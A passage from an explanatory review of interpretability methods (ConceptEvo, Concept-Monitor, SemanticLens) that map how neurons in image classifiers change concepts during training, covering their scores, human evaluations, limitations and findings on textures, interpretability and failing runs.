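and treats every other neuron in the layer as unchanged. It then asks whether a small step in this direction would raise or lower the class's logit, which is the raw score that the network gives a class before converting its scores into probabilities. If $h_c^t$ is the part of the epoch-$t$ network that turns the layer's activations into the logit for class $c$, the answer is the directional derivative

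$$S_n(x) = \nabla h_c^t\bigl(Z^t(x)\bigr)\cdot\Delta Z_n(x).$$

The gradient $\nabla h_c^t$ gives the effect on the logit of a small increase at each point of the map. Suppose that, for one photograph, the neuron's activation rose by 3 at a point where the gradient is 0.2, and by 1 at a point where it is −0.1. Then $S_n(x) = 0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$. The result is positive, so on this photograph the change favours "bow tie". The importance score is the share of the class's images for which that is true:

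$$I_n = \frac{|\{x\in X_c : S_n(x) > 0\}|}{|X_c|}.$$

A score of 0.92, for instance, would mean that the change favoured the class on 92% of its images. That would be unusually high, since only about 0.5% of scores were above 0.8 in a set of examples from VGG16, a smaller relative of VGG19.

Park and colleagues were surprised that several of the important changes for "bow tie" ended in hands, necks or faces. They found that over 70% of the bow tie training images showed a person wearing one. The network had apparently learned to use the wearer as a clue. A developer who wanted it to recognise a bow tie lying on a table would have reason to add such pictures, although the score alone doesn't measure how badly the network would do on them.

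The score measures how often a change helps, not how much, so a neuron whose change raises the logit by a tiny amount on every image gets a perfect 1. The score can also be high when no concept has changed. Suppose a neuron responded to necks at both epochs, but twice as strongly at the later one. Then $\Delta Z_n(x)$ equals the original activation map, and if necks already counted towards "bow tie", the doubling would count as an important evolution. Activations can easily grow this way during training, so a high score is evidence of a new concept only if the neuron's top images have also changed.

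### Putting neurons back to an earlier state

To test the score, Park and colleagues replaced some neurons' activation maps in a later checkpoint with the ones from an earlier checkpoint, then measured how much accuracy the network lost. If the score works, undoing the changes it ranks highest should lower accuracy the most.

They chose checkpoints where the training accuracy was closest to 25%, 50% and 75%. These were epochs 5, 21 and 207 for VGG16, epochs 1, 11 and 121 for InceptionV3, and epochs 1, 3 and 96 for ConvNeXt. For each class they sampled 128 images, about a tenth of the total, scored all the neurons, and divided each layer's neurons into four equal groups by importance. Reverting neurons one at a time would have taken too much computation, so they reverted one group at a time in each layer and averaged the effects across layers. They repeated the procedure with five samples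 and averaged the results over 100 randomly chosen classes.

Reverting the most important quarter of the neurons reduced accuracy most, and the drop shrank with each less important quarter. Reverting a random quarter had an effect between those of the two middle quarters. The same order held for accuracy on test images. Reverting the least important quarter sometimes improved accuracy, which suggests that some changes make a particular class harder to recognise, perhaps because they help with other classes.

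This is good evidence for the ranking, especially since the score uses the earlier network's gradient and the test uses the later network. The size of the drops is harder to interpret. By epoch 21, the network's later layers have adapted to inputs that differ from the epoch 5 activation maps, so some of the drop may come from this mismatch. The mismatch also affects the random quarter, so the comparison between groups is more trustworthy than any single drop.

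The test also doesn't measure whether the map is accurate. The importance score depends only on activations and gradients, so it would be the same even if ConceptEvo had put every neuron in the wrong place.

### Asking people whether neighbours belong together

Evidence for the map comes from a study with 260 participants. Each participant saw a group of neurons that ConceptEvo had placed close together, mixed with some from elsewhere. They picked out the neurons that seemed to share a meaning, without being told how many didn't belong, and briefly described the shared concept. The study produced 10,950 judgements, or about 42 per person.

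Park and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well these judgements matched the map. The AUC is the probability that a neuron from the group ranks above an intruder, so guessing would give 0.5. It was 0.90 when all the neurons came from the base model and 0.86 when they came from different networks and epochs. Using the images to place neurons therefore made the match only slightly worse, at least for the groups in the study.

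The written descriptions were less uniform. To compare them, Park and colleagues used a language model that gives a high similarity to phrases with related meanings, such as "vehicle wheels" and "trucks". Any two descriptions from the study, whatever neurons they referred to, had an average similarity of 0.28. Descriptions of the same group scored higher:

| Source of the neurons | Average similarity |
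|---|---|
| Groups that the researchers picked by hand | 0.455 |
| Base model | 0.40 |
| One network at different epochs | 0.40 |
| Different networks and epochs | 0.38 |
| Baseline: all descriptions | 0.28 |

The hand-picked groups probably give the fairest ceiling, since people often use different words even when they agree. The groups from different networks and epochs scored a little over halfway between the baseline and that ceiling. People saw related things in them, but the concepts were often less clear than the "dog face" and "car wheel" of the published examples.

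Some of the disagreement may come from raters' mistakes. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Amazon Mechanical Turk workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time in a test with five neurons that had clear concepts, such as "lizard". If Park and colleagues' participants made mistakes at a similar rate, even a perfect map would have had an AUC below 1.

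A more basic limit of the study is that participants saw only the images each neuron responded to most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that such a test can't catch a description that is too broad. Two neurons might share their top ten images but respond differently to thousands of others, and participants couldn't have noticed.

Studying the whole range was expensive until recently. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three people rate every image in the probing dataset would cost around $600 for one neuron and one description. They cut the cost about 150-fold by choosing the most informative images and allowing for raters' errors, which would make a stricter version of the ConceptEvo study affordable.

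### Comparison with maps made one epoch at a time

Park and colleagues also compared ConceptEvo with two methods for fully trained networks, NeuroCartography and ACE. NeuroCartography is an earlier system by Park and several of the same colleagues. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) describes it as grouping neurons within one layer that respond to the same inputs, so its concepts depend on the layer. ACE represents concepts as image segments and places them according to how they activate a layer.

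They applied all three methods to VGG16 at epochs 2, 5 and 207 and compared where each placed car-related items. On ConceptEvo's map, the car neurons stayed at the top left throughout. On NeuroCartography's map, they flipped, rotated and shifted between epochs. ACE's car segments also moved a long way because ACE uses the layer's activations as coordinates, and those activations had changed.

A loss like $J_1$ depends only on inner products, which stay the same when all the embeddings are rotated together: for any rotation $Q$, $(Qv_n)\cdot(Qv_m) = v_n\cdot v_m$. Two runs of such a method can therefore learn the same relationships but produce maps that are rotated relative to each other, depending on their random starting values. ConceptEvo avoids this by learning the coordinates once and reusing them.

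The comparison confirms that a shared space is necessary, but it was a weak test. Neither of the other methods was built to compare epochs, and the evidence is a visual inspection of one network and one kind of concept. A harder test would have rotated NeuroCartography's maps into the best possible agreement before comparing them. If that had removed most of the misalignment, researchers could build a new map at each epoch without relying on a base model.

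### Concepts that the base model lacks

Relying on a base model limits ConceptEvo to describing images in terms of what that model's neurons responded to. Suppose a new network develops a neuron for ladders and the base model, VGG19, has none. The neuron's top images might show ladders on fire engines, against houses and in orchards. The embeddings of these images would reflect red vehicles, windows and leaves, so the ladder neuron would land somewhere among those concepts, and nothing would indicate that ladders were missing from the map.

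This matters for tracking because neurons can pass through intermediate stages that no finished network contains. Network Dissection has a similar difficulty with stages that Broden has no label for. ConceptEvo has an advantage, though, because its list of concepts comes from a network and so includes things that people have never thought to name.

Many images have no direct position either. Only images in the top ten of some VGG19 neuron receive an embedding from $J_2$, so the 5,504 channels can cover at most 55,040 images, or 4.3% of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images. Another network's top images could easily fall outside this set. Park and colleagues therefore use a random tenth of the images, about 128,000, which raises the maximum coverage to 43%. However, a neuron's top ten from this smaller pool will usually be weaker examples than its top ten from the full collection.

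If only some of a neuron's top images have a direct position, ConceptEvo averages those and ignores the rest. In the example above, if the lorry had no direct position, the epoch-20 neuron would move from (4, 0) to (3.5, 0.5), even though its responses were the same. If none of the images has a direct position, ConceptEvo uses indirect ones. It finds the base neurons that each image activates most, pairs images that have such neurons in common, and learns the missing positions from these pairs. Indirect positions may be less reliable because, if the system ranks neurons by their raw activations, those with naturally large values will appear in many images' lists and make unrelated images look alike.

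Every neuron has ten top images, so every neuron gets a position on the map, even one that still has its random starting weights. If the images have nothing in common, their average tends towards the middle. A neuron in the middle may therefore have learned nothing yet, or it may respond to several clear but unrelated concepts. The spread of the ten image embeddings around their average would give some idea of how reliable a position is.

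Khan and colleagues also object that changing the base model or the probing dataset means learning the whole space again. Positions in the old and new spaces would not be comparable, so a team would have to choose a base model and dataset before it began monitoring its runs. Repeating an analysis with a second base model would at least show which movements depend on the choice of base model.

### Ten images out of 128,000

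A neuron's position on the map depends only on its responses to fewer than 0.01% of the images. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) measures how much such a small selection leaves out. The researchers removed each neuron of ResNet-50 in turn and recorded the effect on the network's accuracy and loss for 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The 15 photographs that activated a neuron most accounted for an average of 0.26% of its total effect. The top tenth accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

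A photograph in the top 15 still matters nearly nine times as much as an average one, so it makes sense to start with the strongest responses. But they can be misleading about what a neuron does. One ResNet-50 neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. ConceptEvo would probably place it near neurons that respond to winter scenes. If the neuron stopped responding to dogs during training, it wouldn't move on the map. If its response to dogs became stronger than its response to skiing, it would jump, even if both responses had changed only slightly.

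*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) similarly reports that networks use several ranges of a neuron's activation in their decisions and that different ranges need different explanations. A tracker could therefore place each neuron on the map several times, once for its strongest responses and again for weaker ones. ConceptEvo's averaging step would work for any set of images that have positions, but a study would have to establish whether the weaker responses are coherent enough for an average to be meaningful.

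### Who names the concepts

ConceptEvo outputs positions and image patches, and a person has to look at the patches to tell that a cluster represents car wheels. Khan and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle for large networks, because someone has to describe every neuron. For a quick look at a training run, it may be enough to name a few clusters on the base model's map and watch how neurons move between them. Answering a specific question, such as when the first neuron for stairs appeared, is harder because "stairs" has no position of its own on the map, so a researcher must first find a neuron that detects them.

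## Placing neurons among word embeddings

Khan and colleagues built Concept-Monitor's map from words, so "stairs" has its own position on it. Each word's position comes from its text embedding, a list of numbers that CLIP produces, and related words tend to have similar embeddings. Concept-Monitor places each neuron near the words that fit it best, so anyone can read a neuron's approximate concept from the words around it. CLIP is already trained, so Concept-Monitor doesn't have to learn an embedding space.

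### From scores to positions

Concept-Monitor starts with a concept detector, which is any method that scores how well each word in the concept set fits a neuron. Khan and colleagues mostly used CLIP-Dissect, but Network Dissection's IoU also works. Concept-Monitor uses all the scores, whereas a labelling method keeps only the highest-scoring word, so the second- and third-best words can also affect a neuron's position.

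Let $s_i^n$ be neuron $n$'s score for word $w_i$, and let $f(w_i)$ be the word's text embedding. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the neuron's position $u_n$ is the weighted mean of the embeddings:

$$\lambda_i^n = \frac{e^{s_i^n/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{|S|} e^{s_j^n/T}}, \qquad u_n = \sum_{i=1}^{|S|}\lambda_i^n f(w_i).$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of words in the concept set, and the temperature $T$ controls how strongly the highest-scoring words dominate. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so every neuron is placed among the word embeddings.

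Suppose the concept set has only three words, and a neuron scores 0.30 for "striped", 0.28 for "dog" and 0.10 for "car". The weights are then:

| Temperature | "striped" | "dog" | "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

At $T = 0.01$, "striped" gets $e^{(0.30-0.28)/0.01} = e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of "dog", so the neuron lies close to "striped". At $T = 0.5$, the factor is only 1.04, so the neuron ends up near the middle of the three words, even though "car" hardly fits it.

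Khan and colleagues tried several temperatures on their ResNet-18 scene classifier. At $T = 0.5$, their measure of concept diversity stayed almost constant throughout training because every neuron was close to the average of all the words. At $T = 0.1$, the finished network's neurons still clustered in one region. They chose $T = 0.01$, where the measure changed most during training. It changed less at lower temperatures, probably because each neuron's position depended on a single word.

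The bunching at $T = 0.1$ comes from the number of concepts. That temperature separates "striped" from "car" in the table, which has only three concepts, but Broden has about 1,200. Suppose one of them scores 0.30 and all the others score 0.10. At $T = 0.1$, each of the others gets only 0.14 times the weight of the best word, but together they get 162 times its weight, leaving it with 0.6% of the total. At $T = 0.01$, the best word keeps over 99.99%.

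A longer concept set can therefore also blur the map. If the best word leads all the others by 0.1, then at $T = 0.01$ it gets 95% of the weight in a list of 1,200 words, but only 52% in a list of 20,000. When Khan and colleagues repeated their analysis with the 20,000 most common English words, the three neurons they were following still moved towards the same landmarks. That is encouraging, but it covers only three of the layer's 512 neurons.

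Choosing the temperature at which the measure changes most during training is also questionable, because that temperature doesn't necessarily put the neurons in the right places. The network's output neurons would provide a better test, because each one should land near the name of its class.

The best temperature also depends on the detector, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving $T$. Khan and colleagues used 0.01 with the cosine cubed measure but 0.1 with soft-WPMI, whose scores are on a different scale. Positions from the two settings aren't directly comparable, even though both use the same words.

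Averaging makes the map less sensitive to noise than a list of labels. Suppose a neuron scores 0.21 for "striped" and 0.20 for "zigzagged", and noise swaps the two scores. Its label changes from "striped" to "zigzagged". On the map, at $T = 0.01$, the weights change from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.27 and 0.73, so the neuron moves a little under half the distance between the two words. That distance should be short because the words have related meanings. With "cat" and "car", the same noise would probably move the neuron much further.

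### The cut-off for an interpretable neuron

The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a neuron with scores of 0.03, 0.01 and −0.17 would have the same position as the neuron in the table, even though none of the words fits it well. The map alone can't show which positions are meaningful.

Khan and colleagues therefore call a neuron interpretable only if its highest score exceeds a cut-off, $\tau$. Concept-Monitor counts these neurons in each layer and sorts them into materials, objects, scenes, textures, colours and parts. In the fully trained ResNet-18, an average of about 106 of the 512 neurons in the last group of layers exceeded the cut-off. The map shows all 512, so most of its points represent neurons without a convincing label.

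Raising the cut-off $\tau$ lowers the number of interpretable neurons, and a high enough value leaves some layers with none. At most of the values that Khan and colleagues tried, the deeper layers still had more neurons for objects and scenes than the earlier ones, so that comparison is fairly robust. The number of interpretable neurons means little by itself because it depends on the cut-off, and each detector needs a different one.

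The cut-off can also reveal that a concept is missing from the list, which ConceptEvo's map can't do. If a neuron detects ladders and no word on the list fits them well, its highest score will probably be low. But if "stairs" fits the pictures of ladders fairly well, the neuron may pass the cut-off and appear next to "stairs".

### Anchor distance

Because CLIP can embed any word, users can add their own reference points, which Khan and colleagues call anchors. Khan and colleagues mark "texture", "plane", "garden" and "stairs" in their plots. They also suggest marking undesirable concepts, such as ones that represent bias, to see whether any neurons move towards them.

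They use anchors to measure concept diversity, too. The anchor distance is the average distance from an anchor to its nearest neuron:

$$d_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i=1}^{|A|}\min_j \|u_j - f(a_i)\|,$$

where $A$ is the set of anchors $a_i$. A low value means that most anchors have a neuron nearby. In most of their experiments, the anchors were all of Broden's labels.

In a two-dimensional example, the anchors "striped", "dog" and "car" are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (4, 3). If all three neurons in a layer are at (0, 0), the distances from the anchors to the nearest neuron are 0, 4 and 5, so the anchor distance is 3. If one neuron moves to (4, 1), the distances become 0, 1 and 2, and the anchor distance falls to 1.

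A single neuron produced all of that improvement. Adding another hundred neurons at (0, 0) would leave the anchor distance at 1, so the measure can't distinguish a layer with a balanced mix of concepts from one in which nearly every neuron detects stripes. It also doesn't depend on whether the network uses a neuron. The neuron at (4, 1) would count even if its highest score were below the cut-off, or if ablating it didn't change the network's predictions.

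Adding neurons cannot raise the anchor distance, so the measure favours wide layers. Khan and colleagues measured 0.39 for ResNet-18 and 0.31 for ResNet-50, whose last group of layers has 2,048 neurons, compared with 512 in ResNet-18. Some of this difference may come from the number of neurons. Repeating the measurement on random samples of 512 ResNet-50 neurons would show how much.

The geometry of CLIP's embeddings causes another problem. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) reports that CLIP's text embeddings lie close together even for unrelated words. As a simplified case, suppose every embedding has length 1 and any two words have a cosine similarity of 0.7. Any two words are then $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.77$ apart, but each word is only about $\sqrt{1 - 0.7} \approx 0.55$ from the centre of all the words.

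A layer with every neuron at the centre would therefore have an anchor distance of 0.55. A layer whose neurons sit exactly on a quarter of the anchors would have a worse anchor distance, $0.75 \times 0.77 \approx 0.58$, even though its neurons cover about 300 of Broden's concepts.

Real words have close neighbours, such as "dog" and "puppy", which weakens this effect. The effect may still help explain why Khan and colleagues found a higher anchor distance at very low temperatures, where each neuron sits almost exactly on one word. Their explanation is that a single word describes a neuron incompletely, especially a polysemantic one.

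*The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) notes that CLIP's embeddings are also denser in some regions than in others. A move of 0.1 might take a neuron past many concepts in a dense region and past none in a sparse one. Anchor distance is therefore most useful for comparing checkpoints of a single run, with the detector, temperature and anchors held fixed.

### Comparison with ConceptEvo

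Khan and colleagues criticise ConceptEvo for having to learn its space, possibly more than once, and for needing people to describe the neurons. The first criticism is weaker if a team keeps the same base model and images, because it then learns the space only once. On one NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, Park and colleagues took less than 30 minutes to embed the base model's neurons and less than 3 hours to embed the images. Placing the neurons of each further checkpoint took up to an hour. If a team placed 40 checkpoints at an hour each, learning the space would take less than a tenth of the total time.

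An hour is also less than the 1.56 hours that ConvNeXt took to train for one epoch, so ConceptEvo could keep up with that run. Concept-Monitor also has to process its probing images at every checkpoint, but it is probably much faster, since CLIP-Dissect can label several layers in minutes.

Concept-Monitor has a clearer advantage when the probing dataset changes. New images may change a neuron's scores, but the word embeddings stay fixed, so the neuron's old and new positions are in the same coordinate system. But switching to another version of CLIP would move all the word embeddings, just as a new base model changes ConceptEvo's whole map.

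CLIP can affect a neuron's position twice, first through the detector's scores and then through the text embeddings. If CLIP-Dissect mislabels a stripe-detecting neuron as "zebra", Concept-Monitor places it among the animals. Using Network Dissection as the detector removes CLIP's influence on the scores, but CLIP's text embeddings still affect the map. ConceptEvo does not use CLIP, but it depends on the concepts that its base model happened to learn.

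The criticism about human labour is stronger. Following a layer of 512 neurons over 40 checkpoints requires 20,480 descriptions, more than anyone would want to write by hand. Concept-Monitor generates them automatically, though Oikarinen and Weng's own evaluation of CLIP-Dissect suggests that many will be wrong or only roughly right.

ConceptEvo has an advantage when a neuron's concept has no name. For the neuron that responded to dark-eyed circles, Concept-Monitor would have to average the embeddings of words such as "eye", "black" and "circle", and the result might lie closer to something unrelated. ConceptEvo would place it near other neurons that respond to the same photographs.

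Distances between words can also be a poor guide to what a neuron responds to. When Khan and colleagues replaced CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection, neuron 373's label became "amphitheatre", so the neuron no longer moved towards "texture". The rows of seats in an amphitheatre form a repeating pattern, so both labels might describe the same photographs, but the words are far apart on the map. The other two neurons moved much as they had with CLIP-Dissect, and all three did so with MILAN.

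ConceptEvo also has better evidence that its map makes sense to people, because participants in Park and colleagues' study mostly grouped neurons as the map did. Concept-Monitor has no comparable study of its map. Its detectors agreed on a few neurons, which is some evidence of robustness but doesn't show that neighbouring neurons respond to similar things. Researchers could check this by running Park and colleagues' test on Concept-Monitor's map.

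### Placing neurons by images and naming them afterwards

It is possible to use CLIP without letting a word list determine the positions. SemanticLens, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, takes the images that activate a neuron most, typically 30, and crops each to the part that mattered for the neuron. The neuron's position is the average of CLIP's image embeddings for these crops:

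$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x \in E_k} F(x),$$

where $E_k$ is the set of crops for neuron $k$ and $F$ is CLIP's image encoder. This is the same averaging that ConceptEvo uses, but CLIP can embed any image directly, so there is no base model and no image without a position.

Cropping helps separate concepts that usually appear together. Dreyer and colleagues point out that a neuron for noses and a neuron for eyes respond to many of the same photographs of faces. ConceptEvo would probably place these neurons close together because it compares whole photographs. Crops of noses should have different embeddings from crops of eyes.

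SemanticLens can then name a neuron by comparing its position with the embeddings of candidate words. To reduce the influence of irrelevant content, it subtracts the neuron's similarity to an empty text. If no word fits better than the empty text, the neuron remains unlabelled but keeps its position.

This proved useful for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, in which three neurons that mattered for the class "ox" matched none of the listed words. Dreyer and colleagues looked at the images and found that the neurons responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which were all correlated with oxen in the training data. Concept-Monitor would have placed these neurons among the listed words that scored highest, although its cut-off might have flagged them as uninterpretable.

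Distances to words are harder to use in SemanticLens, which places neurons by their images. According to *When Text and Images Don't Mix*, CLIP's text and image embeddings occupy widely separated regions, and the cosine similarity between a photograph and its correct label is typically only about 0.25. A SemanticLens neuron will therefore be far from every word, including the right one. Concept-Monitor avoids this gap because it builds both neuron positions and anchors from text embeddings.

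Dreyer and colleagues demonstrated SemanticLens on finished networks and compared two versions of ResNet-50, one trained more extensively than the other. The less extensively trained version had a neuron for mop-like textures, which it used to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a mop-like coat. The more extensively trained version had a neuron specific to the Komondor. Because these were separate networks, the comparison can't show whether a single neuron would narrow its response from mops and dogs to the dog alone. Placing checkpoints from a single training run on the map would test this directly.

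## What the trackers show about healthy and failing training runs

In a healthy training run, an image classifier learns simple patterns first and objects later. Studies disagree about whether individual neurons follow the same order. A neuron that ends up detecting cars may have detected a texture earlier, or it may have matched no clear concept.

### Textures before objects

Khan and colleagues found a texture stage early in the training of their ResNet-18 scene classifier. At the end of the first epoch, the neurons in the last group of layers lay close to the word "texture" on Concept-Monitor's map, and none of the interpretable ones had a label from Broden's object or scene categories. As training went on, the neurons spread out and labels from those categories appeared. Most of the movement came early, and neurons 114 and 168, for example, kept their positions for the last 30 of the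 40 epochs.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of Network Dissection, reports no sign that object and part detectors started as texture or material detectors. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. At intervals during training, they labelled the 256 neurons of conv5, its last convolutional layer. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through the photographs, though one neuron detected snowy mountains as early as step 2,446.

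Individual neurons did change concept, though. Neuron 74 switched from detecting roads to detecting cars, and neuron 108 switched from roads to airplanes. These changes make sense, since cars stand on roads and airplanes on runways. Roads, cars and airplanes presumably all count as objects in Broden, so both neurons stayed in the same category.

The timing of the two studies is compatible. Khan and colleagues trained on 365,000 photographs in batches of 256, which is about 1,400 steps per epoch. Their first checkpoint therefore came long before object detectors appeared in AlexNet, and their epoch 10 checkpoint, at about 15,700 steps, came after. The studies differ on what the neurons responded to before object detectors appeared.

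The labelling method probably explains part of this. Early in training, a neuron with a weak preference for stripes might score below Network Dissection's IoU cut-off of 0.04, so it would appear to go straight from having no concept to detecting cars. Concept-Monitor's map would still show the preference for stripes.

Khan and colleagues repeated their analysis with Network Dissection and MILAN as the concept detectors and reported the same pattern, which seems to count against this explanation. However, the three neurons they followed could have started in a cluster for another reason. If a neuron's best IoU is 0.03 and its other scores are 0, the best-matching of 1,200 words gets less than 2% of the total weight at a temperature of 0.01, so the neuron lies near the average of all the words. A layer of such neurons would form a tight cluster whether they responded most to textures, to objects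 or to no particular concept.

Architecture may matter too. ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations according to their average and spread in the current batch of images. When Zhou and colleagues added it to their baseline AlexNet, accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but far fewer concept detectors emerged. They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its representation during training, so that a concept carried by one neuron spreads over several. When they randomly rotated conv5's activations in a separate experiment, the layer kept all its information but lost 80% of its distinct detectors. If such rotation happens gradually in ResNet-18, a neuron's best label could pass through several categories during training. Labelling neurons in training snapshots of the batch-normalised AlexNet would test this.

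The choice of layer could also contribute. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) estimated how many of a layer's dimensions encode shape and how many encode texture. They repainted photographs in different textures to make pairs of images that share a shape but not a texture, or a texture but not a shape. If a neuron's activations correlate across pairs that share a shape, the neuron carries information about shape. Adding up the correlations for each type of pair over the layer gives the two estimates.

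They applied this to 18 checkpoints of ResNet-50, from epoch 0 to epoch 90. In the last group of layers, the share for shape rose during training and the share for texture fell. Even there, texture remained more common than shape, with an estimated 692 of the 2,048 dimensions for texture and 349 for shape in the finished network. In the group before it, the share for shape rose only marginally. AlexNet's conv5 may be more like this second-to-last group, because three more layers follow conv5, while ResNet's last group leads almost directly to the output.

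The shift away from texture in the last layers of ResNets is fairly well supported, because Islam and colleagues and Khan and colleagues found it with very different methods. But a layer's balance can change without most of its neurons moving from one category to the other. Texture detectors might stay the same while neurons with no clear concept become object detectors, which would fit what Zhou and colleagues saw in AlexNet. To find out whether individual neurons switch, someone would have to label every neuron in one network at closely spaced checkpoints, using both methods and recording even the scores that fall below the cut-off.

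### Interpretability in longer runs

Khan and colleagues found more interpretable neurons at later stages of training, but a study that used a different measure found nearly the opposite.

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) scored neurons by how predictable they are. A program receives the images that activate a neuron most and least. It then measures how similar two new images look to each set to decide which of the two activates the neuron more. The score is the program's estimated probability of choosing correctly, averaged over 20 such tasks, and chance is 0.5. Across individual neurons, the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with those from human participants.

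Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs and scored its neurons after each one. The average score jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, mostly because of the later layers, and then declined while accuracy continued to rise. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as one for the colour blue, which is weak evidence that a picture shows a fish, and later replaces them with more complex detectors that are harder to understand. The top images of neurons whose scores fell sharply fit this account, and so does the texture stage in ResNet-18.

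A neuron that switches from detecting blue to detecting dogs can become less interpretable by the measure based on image similarity and more interpretable by the one based on Broden concepts. Pictures that activate a blue detector look very much alike, so it scores high on similarity. A dog detector responds to different breeds in different poses, so its pictures are less alike, but "dog" is in Broden and describes the detector well.

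Dreyer and colleagues followed networks for much longer, up to 400 epochs, on a small subset of ImageNet. They measured clarity, which is high when the images that most activate a neuron resemble each other, and redundancy, which is high when neurons have close counterparts in the same layer. Their first checkpoint came at epoch 39, by which time any texture stage had probably ended.

| Network | Epochs | Clarity (%) | Redundancy (%) |
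|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 39 to 399 | 45.7 → 43.3 | 85.3 → 82.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 39 to 199 | 51.2 → 46.6 | 91.6 → 88.4 |
| VGG-13 | 39 to 399 | 42.2 → 42.7 | 82.8 → 81.3 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 39 to 399 | 36.4 → 33.8 | 82.0 → 76.7 |

Redundancy fell in all four networks, so neurons in the same layer became less alike. Clarity fell in three, which Dreyer and colleagues take as a sign of more complex concepts. This surprised them because, among networks trained on all of ImageNet, the more extensively trained ones had clearer neurons. They suspect that these four networks memorised the small ImageNet subset they were trained on. The changes are small, and some may be noise. ResNet-50's clarity fell from 51.2 at epoch 39 to 43.5 at epoch 79, then rose to 47.3 at epoch 119, so two neighbouring checkpoints could differ by more than the other networks changed in the whole run.

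### Learning rates that are too high

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. If it is too high, the steps overshoot and the network may lose what it has learned. Park and colleagues deliberately trained three networks with too high a learning rate and used ConceptEvo to see what happened to the networks' concepts.

They measured concept diversity by differential entropy. If $p(x)$ is the density of neurons along one axis of the map, the entropy is

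$$h = -\int p(x)\,\ln p(x)\,dx,$$

and they averaged it over the axes. The value is higher when the neurons are more spread out, and it can be negative when they are packed closely together.

| Network | Learning rate (usual rate) | Epochs | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, healthy | 0.01 (0.01) | 0, 5, 21, 207 | 1.10, 1.90, 2.06, 2.09 |
| VGG16 | 0.05 (0.01) | 3, 12, 13, 14 | 1.89, 1.48, −1.80, −1.80 |
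| ConvNeXt | 0.02 (0.004) | 13, 14, 15, 16 | 1.83, 1.64, 1.59, 1.52 |
| InceptionV3 | 1.5 (0.045) | 4, 70, 71, 100 | 1.82, 1.32, 1.54, 1.80 |

Shrinking a distribution by a factor of $c$ lowers its entropy by $\ln c$. The fall in VGG16's entropy from 1.48 to −1.80 is therefore what would happen if its neurons' positions shrank to about a 27th of their former spread in a single epoch. VGG16 did not recover in the next 40 epochs. InceptionV3 had its lowest accuracy at epoch 70, when its entropy was 1.32, and both then recovered. Park and colleagues think InceptionV3 recovered because it still had many concepts at its lowest point.

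Park and colleagues suggest that engineers could use such measurements to decide whether to stop a run. The VGG16 collapse is clear enough to support that decision, but the other figures are harder to use. The healthy VGG16 started at 1.10, lower than any value in the failing ConvNeXt run. InceptionV3 fell to 1.32 and recovered, while ConvNeXt was still at 1.52 when they judged it unlikely to recover. An alarm at a fixed level would have stopped the wrong run. A sustained fall seems more informative than a low value, but three failing runs are too few to tell how long or steep the fall has to be.

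The measure is also rough. Park and colleagues computed it from the two-dimensional version of the map because the original 30 dimensions sometimes gave infinite values. UMAP, which produces that version, does not preserve distances exactly. Averaging over separate axes can also miss a loss of diversity. For example, if all the neurons moved onto a diagonal line, they could be as spread out along each axis as before.

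The neurons that remained mostly detected backgrounds. In the last convolutional layers, these made up almost all of VGG16's neurons and over 30% of ConvNeXt's. Park and colleagues describe this as concepts "atrophying" and say the signs were visible before accuracy reached zero. But accuracy was already falling, so the map may not have shown the problem any earlier than the accuracy curve.

Dead neurons could also be a simpler explanation for some of the collapse. An overly high learning rate can leave neurons "dead", with the same output for every image. All images then tie for a dead neuron's top ten, and a program that replaces an image only when another has a higher activation will keep the first ten it processed. Every dead neuron would get the same ten images and the same position on the map. Zimmermann and colleagues left neurons with constant activations out of their analysis, and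 ConceptEvo could do the same. If the collapse then disappeared, counting dead neurons would have revealed the problem without any concepts.

Khan and colleagues ran a similar test with ResNet-18, keeping the learning rate high throughout training. The anchor distance, which is lower when more concepts have a neuron nearby, ended at 0.47, compared with 0.38 in the healthy run. That gap is much larger than the difference of about 0.007 between repeated healthy runs. The neurons began in a cluster, as in the healthy run, but never spread out much. Accuracy was 3%, compared with about 47% in a healthy run, so the failure was clear without the anchor distance.

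### Overfitting

An overfitted network does well on its training images and much worse on new ones. Park and colleagues caused overfitting in VGG16 by removing dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to make memorising harder. In ConvNeXt, they turned off weight decay, which normally keeps the weights small. By epoch 30, VGG16 classified 99% of training images correctly but only 37% of test images. ConvNeXt reached 94% and 57% by epoch 32.

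They then measured how far the average neuron moved on ConceptEvo's map while training accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points:

| Network | Training accuracy | Healthy run | Overfitted run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 25% to 50% | 2.08 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.94 × 10⁻⁴ | −7% |
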